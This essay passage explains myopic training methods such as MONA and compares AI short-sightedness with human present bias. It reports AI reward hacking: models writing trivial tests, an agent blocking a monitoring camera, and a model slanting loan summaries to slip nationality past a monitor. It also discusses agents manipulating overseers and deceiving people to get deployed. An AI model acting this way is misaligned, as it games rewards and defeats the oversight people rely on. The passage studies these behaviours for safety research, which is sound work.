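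MONA is meant to prevent some kinds of reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. A chatbot that flatters users to get better ratings can do this in one step. MONA is meant for hacks that take several steps, in which an early action sets up a large reward later. Farquhar and colleagues expect these hacks to become harder to detect as AI systems learn strategies that people can't follow.

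### Paying for the future in advance

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose, at step i, the action that maximizes

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … (up to the end of the episode)

MONA drops every term after the first and adds an approval reward:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent receives it immediately, so it counts in full even though γ = 0.

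The gym membership from the last section costs 1, the effort of exercising then has a value of −16, and the later benefit is worth 30. A one-step agent without approval goes home, because it counts only the immediate loss of 1 from buying. Suppose an overseer who doesn't discount expects the agent to exercise once it has paid. She values what follows the purchase at 30 − 16 = 14, so buying earns −1 + 14 = 13, and the agent buys. At the next step, exercising earns −16 + 30 = 14, so the agent exercises.

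An overseer could also use approval to teach a one-step agent to peck the early key in Ainslie's pigeon experiment, by immediately giving it 4 units for pecking and 2 for not pecking. The agent wouldn't need the pigeons' early preference for the larger reward, because the overseer would have that preference instead. In this respect, approval is like a fixed payment per gym visit.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

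Farquhar and colleagues describe a MONA agent as indifferent to its own later results. They make this precise with a diagram in which arrows run from each action to the states and rewards it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is maximizing.

Under ordinary training, an action affects every later state, and the rewards from those states all count, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the action still affects later states, but their rewards don't count toward the current choice. By the theorem, the agent has an incentive to control only the next state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Even an agent that knew of an undetectable hack would gain nothing by preparing for it.

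Approval is still on that list, so the agent has an incentive to make an action look more useful than it is. The theorem also doesn't rule out hacks. The first step of a hack might earn a high reward by itself, and the agent could then exploit it. Finally, the theorem only covers what the training objective rewards. The next section discusses whether the trained system really is short-sighted.

### Tests that were too easy

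In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but it wasn't instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program.

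Some made-up scores show the temptation. Suppose thorough tests get a rating of 1, and the program then passes 70 percent of them. Trivial tests get a rating of 0.9, and the program passes them all. Ignoring the length penalty, the totals are

- 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 = 0.80 for thorough tests
- 0.1 × 0.9 + 1 = 1.09 for trivial tests

Ordinary training therefore favors trivial tests. MONA compares only the first terms, 0.10 and 0.09, and favors thorough ones.

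Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method, using the same ratings and rewards for both. Ordinary training achieved a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. When asked for a program to sort a list, the MONA model wrote one that did. The ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged.

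The setting was somewhat artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this affected how it learned.

Filan (2025) raised a more basic doubt in a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors. If trivial and thorough tests are both correct, rating them for correctness gives the model no reason to write thorough ones. Lindner replied that the model didn't write trivial tests to begin with, and that such a rating would give it no reason to start. But he thought the model probably wrote thorough tests mainly because the rating model gave them slightly higher ratings without being told to. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone.

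The experiment shows that MONA can work when the overseer gives even slightly more approval to the honest first step. Lindner considers such a preference realistic, because a person who didn't suspect a hack would still find ten identical tests odd. If the overseer saw no difference, the result would depend on what the model was inclined to do before training.

### How far ahead is too far?

The researchers could vary the horizon more freely in a small simulated world. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in, for nearly twice the reward.

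Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps the agent optimized over, from 1 to 50 (the full length of an episode). They calculated the approval from a policy that did exactly what the designers wanted, then added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

With perfect approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. As noise in the approval increased, agents with the shortest horizons more often failed to push in any box. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizon performed the task well without blocking the camera, but those with longer horizons blocked it.

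A longer horizon includes more of the real rewards and relies less on the overseer's mistaken estimates, but eventually it also includes the reward for the second box. When the researchers changed the camera so that the agent needed two or three boxes to block it, longer horizons remained safe. A designer who doesn't know what the hack is can't know how many steps it takes, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that the choice of horizon would have to be a cautious guess.

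In another experiment, training started from an agent that always blocked the camera. With perfect approval, MONA trained it to push in one box instead. This is good evidence that MONA removes the reward for hacking, since the agent stopped using a hack it already knew rather than merely failing to discover one.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the data released from a neural-network version of this experiment. The ordinarily trained agents hacked in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agents, again with perfect approval, never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent.

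Heath then ran a small pilot in which the overseer had to learn what to approve of. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behavior and how likely it was to be part of the hack, and the difference between the estimates served as the approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

That run is weak evidence about safety. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. Heath also points out that an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has few opportunities to hack. One of the classifiers had learned to recognize the hack, whereas MONA is supposed to work when the overseer can't recognize it. The pilot does show how much of the original success may depend on very good approval.

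### Approval that waits for the result

An overseer could make fewer mistakes by waiting to see how an action turns out, but Farquhar and colleagues found that waiting can undo the benefit of one-step training.

The test used simulated loan applications. The model first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. By design, the "correct" decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

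The model given ordinary training exceeded 0.4. It learned to describe the finances of English applicants, whom it was supposed to reject, more negatively than those of Welsh applicants. A monitor that penalized references to nationality didn't catch this. The model trained with MONA reached about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

The researchers then changed the source of the approval. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, had that copy decide on the loan, and used the resulting score as the approval. The hack returned even though training was still one step at a time. The agent no longer had to coordinate with its later self, because a summary with the right tone led the frozen copy to the rewarded decision.

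Farquhar and colleagues therefore want the overseer to approve an action based on whether it seems useful to her, without seeing what it leads to. In the most cautious version, she judges whether the action would help her finish the task herself. They expect it will often be better for her to judge how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, since people can judge plans they couldn't have come up with. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real outcome and gives each action the same credit as ordinary reinforcement learning would, which makes MONA identical to it.

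Better predictions can also cause problems. In the loan example, an overseer might base her approval on a prediction market. Traders could notice that a summary's tone reveals the applicant's nationality and bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it was likely to do well.

### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo had questioned the whole approach five years earlier, in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). He argued that for any approval an overseer might give, there is an ordinary reward that makes the same behavior optimal. Let M be everything a one-step agent receives for an action, including approval. An ordinary agent has the same best choices if each action earns

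M(this action) − γ × M(best next action)

In the gym example, with γ = 1, M is 13 for buying, 14 for exercising and 30 when the benefit arrives. The formula recovers the original rewards, with 13 − 14 = −1 for buying, 14 − 30 = −16 for exercising and 30 at the end. An overseer who knows enough to give perfect approval could in principle give perfect rewards and let the agent work out the rest.

Ngo also thought the extra work would make one-step training uncompetitive. An overseer may not know whether an email was good until the reply arrives. In ordinary training, she can reward or penalize the agent then, and the training process attributes that reward or penalty to the email. But one-step training requires her to judge the email when the agent sends it.

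Defenders of myopic training accept much of this but reply that myopia limits the damage from the overseer's mistakes. An agent trained over a long horizon can build a strategy around a small error in its reward, while a small error in approval makes one action look slightly too good. The coding experiment supports them, since both methods used the same flawed ratings and only ordinary training led to trivial tests.

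Another of Ngo's objections is harder to answer. Filan recounts Ngo's example of an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the finished book, which would be propaganda for AI. She would like it anyway, either because it had persuaded her or because she expected it to sell. So she approves the paragraph, and her approval immediately rewards the AI for the first step of a long manipulation.

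Lindner conceded that such behavior could be optimal even under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to produce it. An agent that already planned to manipulate its overseer might write that paragraph, but one without such a plan would have to arrive at it through small changes, each of which won more approval than the honest alternative.

Filan offered a story in which small changes would be enough. An AI makes chemicals, and one happens to be mildly intoxicating. The overseer foresees that she will feel good and approve of it later, so she approves now, and the AI learns to make the next one a little stronger. Lindner had no answer to this story and said the question was how often such cases would arise.

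They agreed that the danger is greatest when an overseer correctly predicts that an action will lead to a good-looking result but doesn't see how. If she doesn't foresee the high reward, she has no reason to give the action extra approval, and if she foresees both the reward and the bad way of getting it, she will disapprove. Lindner thinks overseers will rarely foresee the result without the method, though he accepts that a prediction market could produce this combination. The experiments don't show how common it would be with human overseers, because none of them used any.

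### The price of a one-step limit

Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent will, almost by definition, earn less reward than an ordinarily trained one. Their example is "Move 37," which the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see its value in advance would not have rewarded it, so a MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning it.

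Filan thinks the example is less damaging than it sounds. Lee took the move seriously when he saw it, and commentators seemed to understand it once it was on the board. Some openings that Go programs have since discovered are harder to appreciate, but they often make sense to people about ten moves later. Filan suggested training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgment as the approval, to see how far the program could surpass the amateur.

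Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would earn from the next position onward, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. The agent can choose a better move than the expert would have played, as long as that move receives higher approval. Lindner compares this to supervising research, where he often recognizes a good proposal he would not have thought of. He expects MONA agents could become significantly better than people at such work, but he doesn't claim they would match the best agents ordinary training could produce.

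Farquhar and colleagues also concede that MONA does nothing to prevent one-step hacks, such as a chatbot flattering its users. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test without solving the problem, and the penalty for long programs was meant to discourage this. Lindner argues that one-step hacks are easier to notice and fix because the agent has fewer ways to mislead the overseer in a single step. That argument depends on keeping the steps small, since a single step could be a very long document.

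The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, except where even rare, well-disguised failures would be unacceptable. They thought the harm those systems could do was limited enough for developers to try better monitoring first.

### Whose patience is it?

The designers of a MONA agent choose its one-step limit and can lengthen it if the added safety doesn't justify the lost performance. Present bias interferes with the plans of the person with β = 0.7, while the agent's short-sightedness is meant to stop it from making plans that its overseer can't understand.

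But if she becomes the agent's overseer, the agent can acquire her bias. Suppose the agent chooses for her between 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 on day 31, and counts each dollar she receives as one unit of reward. If she sets her approval for waiting on day 30, waiting is worth only 77 to her, so the agent takes the 100. If she had set it a month earlier, when she still preferred the 110, she could have set it at 110, and the agent would have waited.

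## Whether training for the short term yields a short-sighted system

The comparison between people and AI has so far assumed that an AI trained one step at a time doesn't act to influence its later steps. MONA's theorem is about what training rewards, and a behavior may still occur after its reward is removed. The assumption can fail even when the only choice is whether to press a button. Language models provide a different test of the assumption, because they learn by predicting text one small piece at a time yet can write rhyming verse.

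### A button that costs the next agent ten

Xu and Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing adds 1 to its reward in the current episode and subtracts 10 from its reward in the next. An agent that counts both episodes leaves the button alone, but a one-step agent, which counts only the current episode, presses it every time. From the second episode onward, the one-step agent gets 1 − 10 = −9 per episode, compared with 0 if it never pressed.

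Xu and Hubinger nevertheless want agents that reliably press. In their example, not pressing stands for deception, such as behaving well in training just to get deployed. An agent that always takes the 1 wouldn't wait for the payoff from deployment.

But a one-step agent might refrain after all. Suppose it knows that its earlier selves faced the same choice and reasoned as it does. If it presses, its predecessor almost certainly pressed too, and it gets −9. If it refrains, its predecessor almost certainly refrained, and it gets 0. Refraining looks better by 9, even though the agent gives no weight to the future. (The essay says at this point that such agents might "press the button". This looks like a slip, since the argument is for not pressing, and the comments record other sentences left over from an earlier version of the example.)

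The agent doesn't need to be sure that its predecessor made the same choice. If the probability that it did is q, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10q and refraining has an expected value of −10(1 − q), so refraining is better when q is above 0.55.

The predecessor has already chosen, and pressing now adds 1 whatever it did, so an agent that counts only what its action causes will press. An agent that treats its action as evidence of what similar agents do may refrain. Ainslie's smoker also treats one choice as evidence about others, but she is predicting later cigarettes, which she cares about and can still refuse, whereas the one-step agent is inferring an earlier choice that it cannot change.

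An agent can also refrain from pressing without any theory about similar selves. Suppose pressing takes 10 from every agent past step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is in. If it assigns probability p to being past step 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10p, which is negative when p exceeds 10 percent. Xu and Hubinger apply this to an AI that can't tell whether it is still in training or already in use. Such an AI might deceive people because it could already be the one that benefits from the deception.

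They suggest looking for a deliberately "dumb" way of making decisions, in which an agent always defects against its copies and never reasons about which step it is in. They warn that an agent that counts only causal effects might not stay that way, because it could do better by rewriting itself to cooperate. This is less of a problem for a strict one-step agent, because the gain from rewriting itself would come in later steps. A reader raised an objection that is harder to dismiss, which is that training an AI to hold such specific beliefs about its own situation may be about as hard as giving it the right goals.

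Even a perfectly myopic agent might leave the button alone, because doing so could be its goal for the current step. Xu and Hubinger point out that every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that a system is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. They think such goals are unlikely to arise in practice.

### An agent playing against its own past

The button example assumes agents that reason about themselves. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found similar cooperation in agents that were far too simple to reason. Their test is a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent plays against its own previous action:

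| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by 0.5 at the current step and lowers it by 1 at the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0, so the agents should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

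The researchers then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning systems. Many agents learn in parallel, and every few steps the method replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of agents from the best 20 percent. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but in large populations the agents often ended up cooperating. An agent that happens to cooperate benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it scores better than a defector and gets copied. The selection process therefore favored agents that acted as if they valued the next step, even though none had learned to value it.

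Selection over longer periods can't fully explain the cooperation, because it also appeared when the replacement happened after every step. Another possible explanation is that an agent cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its current reward tends to be higher. Krueger and colleagues tested this using Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, with γ = 0 and no selection among agents. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

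This happens because the agent can't see its previous action. When it mostly defects, its defections usually follow other defections and earn −0.5, and when it mostly cooperates, its cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0. Its estimates for the two actions therefore stay close together, even though defecting would earn 0.5 more in any situation. If it could see its previous action, it could compare defecting and cooperating after the same previous action, and would learn to defect.

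The one-step agent in the pigeon experiment could never credit the later food to the early peck. Here, the agent does credit the reward for cooperating to cooperating, because it usually takes the same action twice in a row. It learns to cooperate from this correlation, while Xu and Hubinger's agent reaches the same choice by reasoning.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping. Each agent moves to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of its cooperation goes to whichever agent arrives next. With swapping, cooperators no longer outscored defectors, and cooperation fell to nearly the level seen without selection. But in small populations with replacement after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

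Context swapping did not work well in a more realistic simulation of news recommendations. A simple program predicted which articles users would click, and the articles it placed at the top changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. With population-based training, its predictions improved faster, and the users' interests changed faster and further. The researchers had built these effects on users into the simulation, so the results provide little evidence about how much real recommendation systems change their users. They do show that selection can strengthen such effects without any change to what the program is supposed to maximize.

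Setting γ = 0 therefore controls only one part of training. Developers who train several versions of a system and keep the best one also select among whole agents. This pressure is probably weak when there are few versions and few rounds. A recent comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* makes the same distinction. The usual reinforcement learning methods, which reward individual actions, should teach reward-seeking agents to defect in dilemmas like this one, while selection among whole agents could teach them to collude. The commenter still worries about agents that are uncertain where they are.

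### What the trained system is after

Both the button example and the dilemma assume that the agent seeks reward. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, a post from February 2026, examines how distant an incentive can be and still influence such an agent. But good performance in training doesn't establish that an agent seeks reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

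A learned horizon can be just as hard to identify. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes two possible systems, one that seeks the reward for a whole episode and one that seeks only the return on its current action. Both would normally behave the same way and be equally useful, but the second might be less likely to try to take power from people because it optimizes a single action.

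There is some evidence that current models seek reward. According to Redwood Research, models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to hack their rewards because this raises their score. This doesn't settle how far in the future a score can be and still motivate a model. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by giving models contrasting beliefs, and the same method might also measure this time horizon. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that a score arrives immediately and another to believe that it arrives much later, then see whether only the first copy works for the score.

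### Predicting one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and longest stage of training, it predicts each token of existing text from the ones before it and gets a separate score for each prediction. In one respect this is one-step training, because the text is fixed and the model can't choose a ninth token that makes the tenth easier to predict.

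But at each position the model also computes internal values that it can reuse at later positions. If it predicts the tenth token badly, training adjusts every computation that contributed to the prediction, including those at the third token. Training therefore rewards the model for computing things early that only become useful later.

To measure how much this matters, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained some models normally and others "myopically", so that an error at one token did not change the computations at earlier ones. If the normal models did much better, they must have been preparing for later tokens. If the two did about equally well, the information that helps with the current token must also be what later tokens need.

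In an artificial task that required preparation, the normal models had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic ones did little better than a model that always answers zero. On ordinary text the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 had an average prediction error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't look at earlier tokens had an error of 5.33. So the myopic model, though never trained to prepare for what came next, kept about 94 percent of the benefit of seeing the earlier text.

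The gap grew with size in a second set of models, the largest of which had 2.8 billion parameters. Current systems are far larger, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to them.

### Accountants, rabbits and the end of the line

Later studies look for plans inside trained models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for calling something a plan. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and this representation must shape the words before it.

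In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before it writes "accountant". Among Qwen-3 models, the smallest always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. Inside the larger model, they found features (patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognizable concept) for the word "accountant" that were active before the model had written the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely. Strengthening them in cases where a model had failed made "an" more likely, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

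Hanna and Ameisen report that models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" before giving the answer to a subtraction, as in "there is 1 dog left". This is their reply to the possible objection that the model just treats "an accountant" as one long word, since the subtraction case is harder to explain as a single stored phrase.

Planning a whole line of verse is harder. Hanna and Ameisen describe earlier work in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". The model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit", and a feature for "rabbit" influenced both the rhyme and the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom built the line around it.

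Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest models of each family, a simple program could read information about the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break, about eight tokens before the rhyme. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63 percent of cases in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in all the other models, because they used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme.

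This is a reason to be cautious about evidence based only on reading a model's internal state. *What's the plan?* (2026) nevertheless reports implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers still disagree about how common such planning is, partly because they look for the plan in different places and differ on how strongly it must influence the words in between.

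How far ahead a model looks also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that on one kind of task, the computation before the first output token mostly concerned the next few tokens. On another kind, which required looking ahead, that computation carried much more information about later tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

These results show that a model can prepare for later tokens even when training scores each token separately, but they don't show that its goal extends beyond the current token. The "accountant" feature helps the model predict the current token, since knowing the noun is the best way to choose between "a" and "an", so a one-step agent could use it too. A model that chose a worse token now to get a better result later would be evidence against a short-sighted goal, but next-token training on fixed text never rewards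 that choice. Later stages of training can, because they often use reinforcement learning to reward a complete answer or task. A chat model that has gone through these stages is closer to a fixed-episode agent than to a one-step agent, at least in what it was trained to do.

### Asking models about money and time

Another approach is to ask language models the questions that economists ask people. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), models chose between sums of up to 1,000 dollars at delays from one month to 50 years. All of them discounted the future more steeply than people do.

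Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another amount in 1 to 60 months. They varied the later amount to find where a model was indifferent between the two, then checked which curve best fit the results. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbola closely and an exponential curve poorly. The hyperbola fit more capable models better. But the main analysis left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so it can't show how common stable time preferences are.

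Mazeika and colleagues take the hyperbola as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future. A hyperbola does flatten at long delays, but it can start steep or shallow, so we can't judge how patient a model is from the shape alone.

The most recent of these experiments found that models were more patient than people, the opposite of the 2024 result. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard 27-question test of impatience and fitted a hyperbola that weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + kt). k is about 0.013 per day for people and was below 0.005 for the models, three to eight times lower. 100 dollars in 30 days is worth about 72 dollars now at the human value of k, and about 87 at k = 0.005.

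The studies used different models, amounts and questions, any of which could explain the disagreement. Small changes can also shift results within a single study. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had models reason step by step before answering, a model with 4 billion parameters became more present-biased, while one with 8 billion became more patient.

Researchers also asked models to choose between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and told them to judge the result within one to five years, when only the smaller sum could have arrived. The 4-billion-parameter model chose the larger sum about half the time because its answer depended on the order of the options, not because it judged them equally good. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time. The smaller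 Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

Choices about money are a doubtful measure of patience in people, because people can borrow and save. They are even more doubtful for a language model, which doesn't receive the money and has nothing to spend it on.

### Preference or imitation?

A language model's choices could fit a hyperbolic discount curve simply because people's choices do. Its training text contains many human choices, along with research papers and textbooks about hyperbolic discounting. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data is one reason the values of different large models become more alike.

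The results don't fit very well with the idea that models simply copy the average person, since models were much less patient than people in one study and much more patient in another. But training text also contains financial advice, and a model trained to be a helpful assistant may answer as a sensible adviser would. A questionnaire can't easily separate a model's own preference from its prediction of what such an adviser would choose.

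Looking inside the model helps only a little. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a group of components in the 4-billion-parameter model that influence its choices between sooner and later rewards. Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity could multiply the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, although stronger versions damaged the quality of the writing. This shows that something in the model drives these answers, but a model imitating human patience would need such components too.

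The better test is whether the model's answers stay the same when someone rewords the question, and whether it acts on them. The 4-billion-parameter model partly fails the first part, because reordering the options changed its preference, though only when there was a deadline. Questionnaires don't test whether a model acts on its answers.

If a model did act on its answers, it would hardly matter whether it had copied them. Suppose an assistant manages someone's savings and discounts money hyperbolically, with k = 0.005 per day, always measured from the current date. It can collect 100 dollars in one year or 200 in two. Today these are worth about 35 and 43 dollars, so it plans to wait. A year later the 200 is worth only about 71, so it takes the 100. People show the same preference reversal, and here it costs the owner of the savings 100 dollars whether or not the assistant copied its answers.

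### When an AI could disagree with itself

The savings assistant has an internal conflict because it acts over a long period and judges each reward by how far away it is. A chatbot that answers one question about money and then stops makes no later choice that could go against its plan. The hyperbolic discounting measured so far would matter most in agents that work for months and keep reconsidering what to do.

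The one-step agents at the button also have something like a conflict. While the person with β = 0.7 wants her later self to be patient, each one-step agent would do better if its predecessor had been patient, because the predecessor's press leaves it 10 worse off. By then the press has already happened, and the predecessor had no reason to refrain.

A model that becomes more or less patient when it reasons step by step is a less clear case. It resembles the account in which people have a deliberative system and a more impulsive one, but giving different answers in different circumstances is only inconsistency. To have the kind of conflict that makes commitment useful, the model would have to prefer one answer in advance, expect to give the other, and be willing to act to prevent that.

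Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which one of their own preferences had flipped. Larger models tended to give lower ratings to reversals of preferences they held strongly. The researchers stress that this doesn't show models resisting changes to their values, and the flipped preferences were not about time. But an agent that discounted hyperbolically, foresaw its own preference reversals and disliked them would have the same reason to restrict its later choices as a person who foresees their own present bias.

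## The same remedies tried on a person and on a short-horizon AI

A fixed-episode agent has no preference reversals to foresee, but it can turn down the same offer as a present-biased person. Suppose an investment costs 10 in period 1 and pays 16 in period 2. Three agents hear about it in period 0: a person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, a fixed-episode agent whose episode ends after period 1, and a one-step agent.

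| | Value in period 0 | Value in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.5 × (−10 + 16) = +3 | −10 + 0.5 × 16 = −2 |
| Fixed-episode agent | −10 | −10 |
| One-step agent | 0 | −10 |

All three decline to invest in period 1 and miss a net gain of 6. Only the person ever preferred to invest. The fixed-episode agent rated investing as worse than not investing from the start, and the one-step agent rated them equally until the cost arrived.

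### Binding the agent in advance

Suppose that in period 0 someone offers a contract that forces the agent to invest in period 1.

| | Most it would pay to be bound | Most it would pay to avoid being bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated person | 3 | 0 |
| Naive person | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed-episode agent | 0 | 10 |
| One-step agent | 0 | 0 |

The naive person pays nothing for the contract because she expects to invest anyway. The contract costs the fixed-episode agent 10 and brings it nothing, so the agent would pay almost 10 to avoid it.

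The one-step agent accepts any contract that is free today, whether it commits the agent to invest or never to invest. It would also give up 1,000 in the next period for a payment of 1 now. We therefore can't infer from its consent whether a contract is good for it or for anyone else. The gym members who agreed both to go more and to go less showed a milder form of the same problem.

The contract works on every agent in the table once it is in force. A person would ask for it because she is in conflict with herself, but an engineer who wants an AI to invest can impose it by removing the option to refuse. The engineer then has to know that the investment is good, because the contract would bind the AI equally to a bad one.

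An AI that plans over a moving horizon could choose to commit itself in advance, but here it would choose the wrong commitment. If it counts two periods, the investment is worth −10 when it evaluates it in period 0 and +6 when it evaluates it in period 1. In period 0, it would therefore pay up to 10 for a contract that stops it from investing later.

### Telling the agent about its own bias

A person who learns about her present bias changes her forecast of what she will do. She still sees the −2 in period 1, so learning about the bias helps only if she then finds a way to bind herself. Only a naive person can benefit, because a sophisticated person already has the right forecast.

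Even she may need to learn a lot before she wants a contract, because she expects to invest as long as she believes her β will be above 10/16, or 0.625. By the measure of awareness that Carrera and colleagues used, the information about past visits would have lowered the gym members' believed β only from 0.84 to about 0.78, when their true β was 0.55. People with those beliefs would still turn down the contract in period 0 and then refuse the investment in period 1, when it would be worth −1.2 to them.

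Telling the fixed-episode agent how it will behave gives it nothing it can use. It already plans to refuse in period 1, and although it does ignore period 2, knowing this would not help it reach any of its goals.

### Agreeing now to save later

People often accept a sacrifice more easily when it starts later. *Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2004) describes a retirement savings plan based on this. Employees agreed in advance to save part of their future pay raises, and they could leave the plan at any time. The first company to try the plan offered it to employees who had declined an adviser's suggestion to save more immediately. Of these, 78 percent joined, and 80 percent of those who joined were still in the plan at the fourth raise. Participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay in 40 months.

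The person with β = 0.5 would sign up for a plan like this in period 0, when investing is worth +3. But if she can leave freely, she will leave in period 1, when it is worth −2. She stays only if the trouble of leaving outweighs the 2 she would gain by leaving then. The plan therefore needs a preference reversal to get her in and some inertia to keep her there, but she doesn't need to know about either.

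The fixed-episode agent would not sign. If someone enrolled it by default, it would leave unless the penalty for leaving exceeded 10. The one-step agent would sign, but it would also leave later unless the penalty exceeded 10.

The plan's success could have explanations other than a preference reversal. Savings rise only when pay does, so take-home pay never has to fall, which matters to people who hate losses. Joining was also voluntary, and the company had no randomly selected group to compare with the employees who joined.

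Many employers have since made such increases the default. Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler reported in 2013 that about 85 percent of employees accepted the default, but they mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) found that in 21 company plans, only 43 percent of employees increased their savings on the first scheduled date, 36 percent on the second and 29 percent on the third.

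Preference reversal may explain some of the drop from 85 to 43 percent, but the two figures come from different companies, and people who had not opted out may never have noticed the default. In a much larger set of plans, run by the investment company Vanguard, acceptance stayed at about 60 percent for three years.

Default increases had a small effect on savings. Choi and colleagues compared employees hired in the year before and the year after nine firms introduced automatic savings policies. Default increases raised long-run saving by 0.2 percent of income at the two firms that added them to automatic enrollment. Most of the increases would have happened anyway, and employees who left a firm cashed out 42 percent of their balances. With acceptance rates like Vanguard's, the estimate rises to 0.9 percent, generously assuming that none of the extra increases would have happened otherwise.

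Choi and colleagues describe a model in which present bias causes both the gain and the loss. A present-biased employee puts off the chore of opting out, so her savings grow. When she changes jobs and can get at the money, she spends it.

### Paying the agent at once

A bonus paid in period 1 requires no plan, no forecast and no conflict. Let the investment cost c now and pay v in the next period, and let b be the bonus. The person invests if

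b − c + βδv > 0, which means b > c − βδv

With c = 10, v = 16, β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the person needs a bonus of more than 10 − 8 = 2 in period 1. The fixed-episode agent and the one-step agent give v zero weight in period 1, so their bonus has to cover the full cost of 10. If the bonus came in period 2, the person would need more than 4, because she counts it at half its value, and no amount would be enough for either AI.

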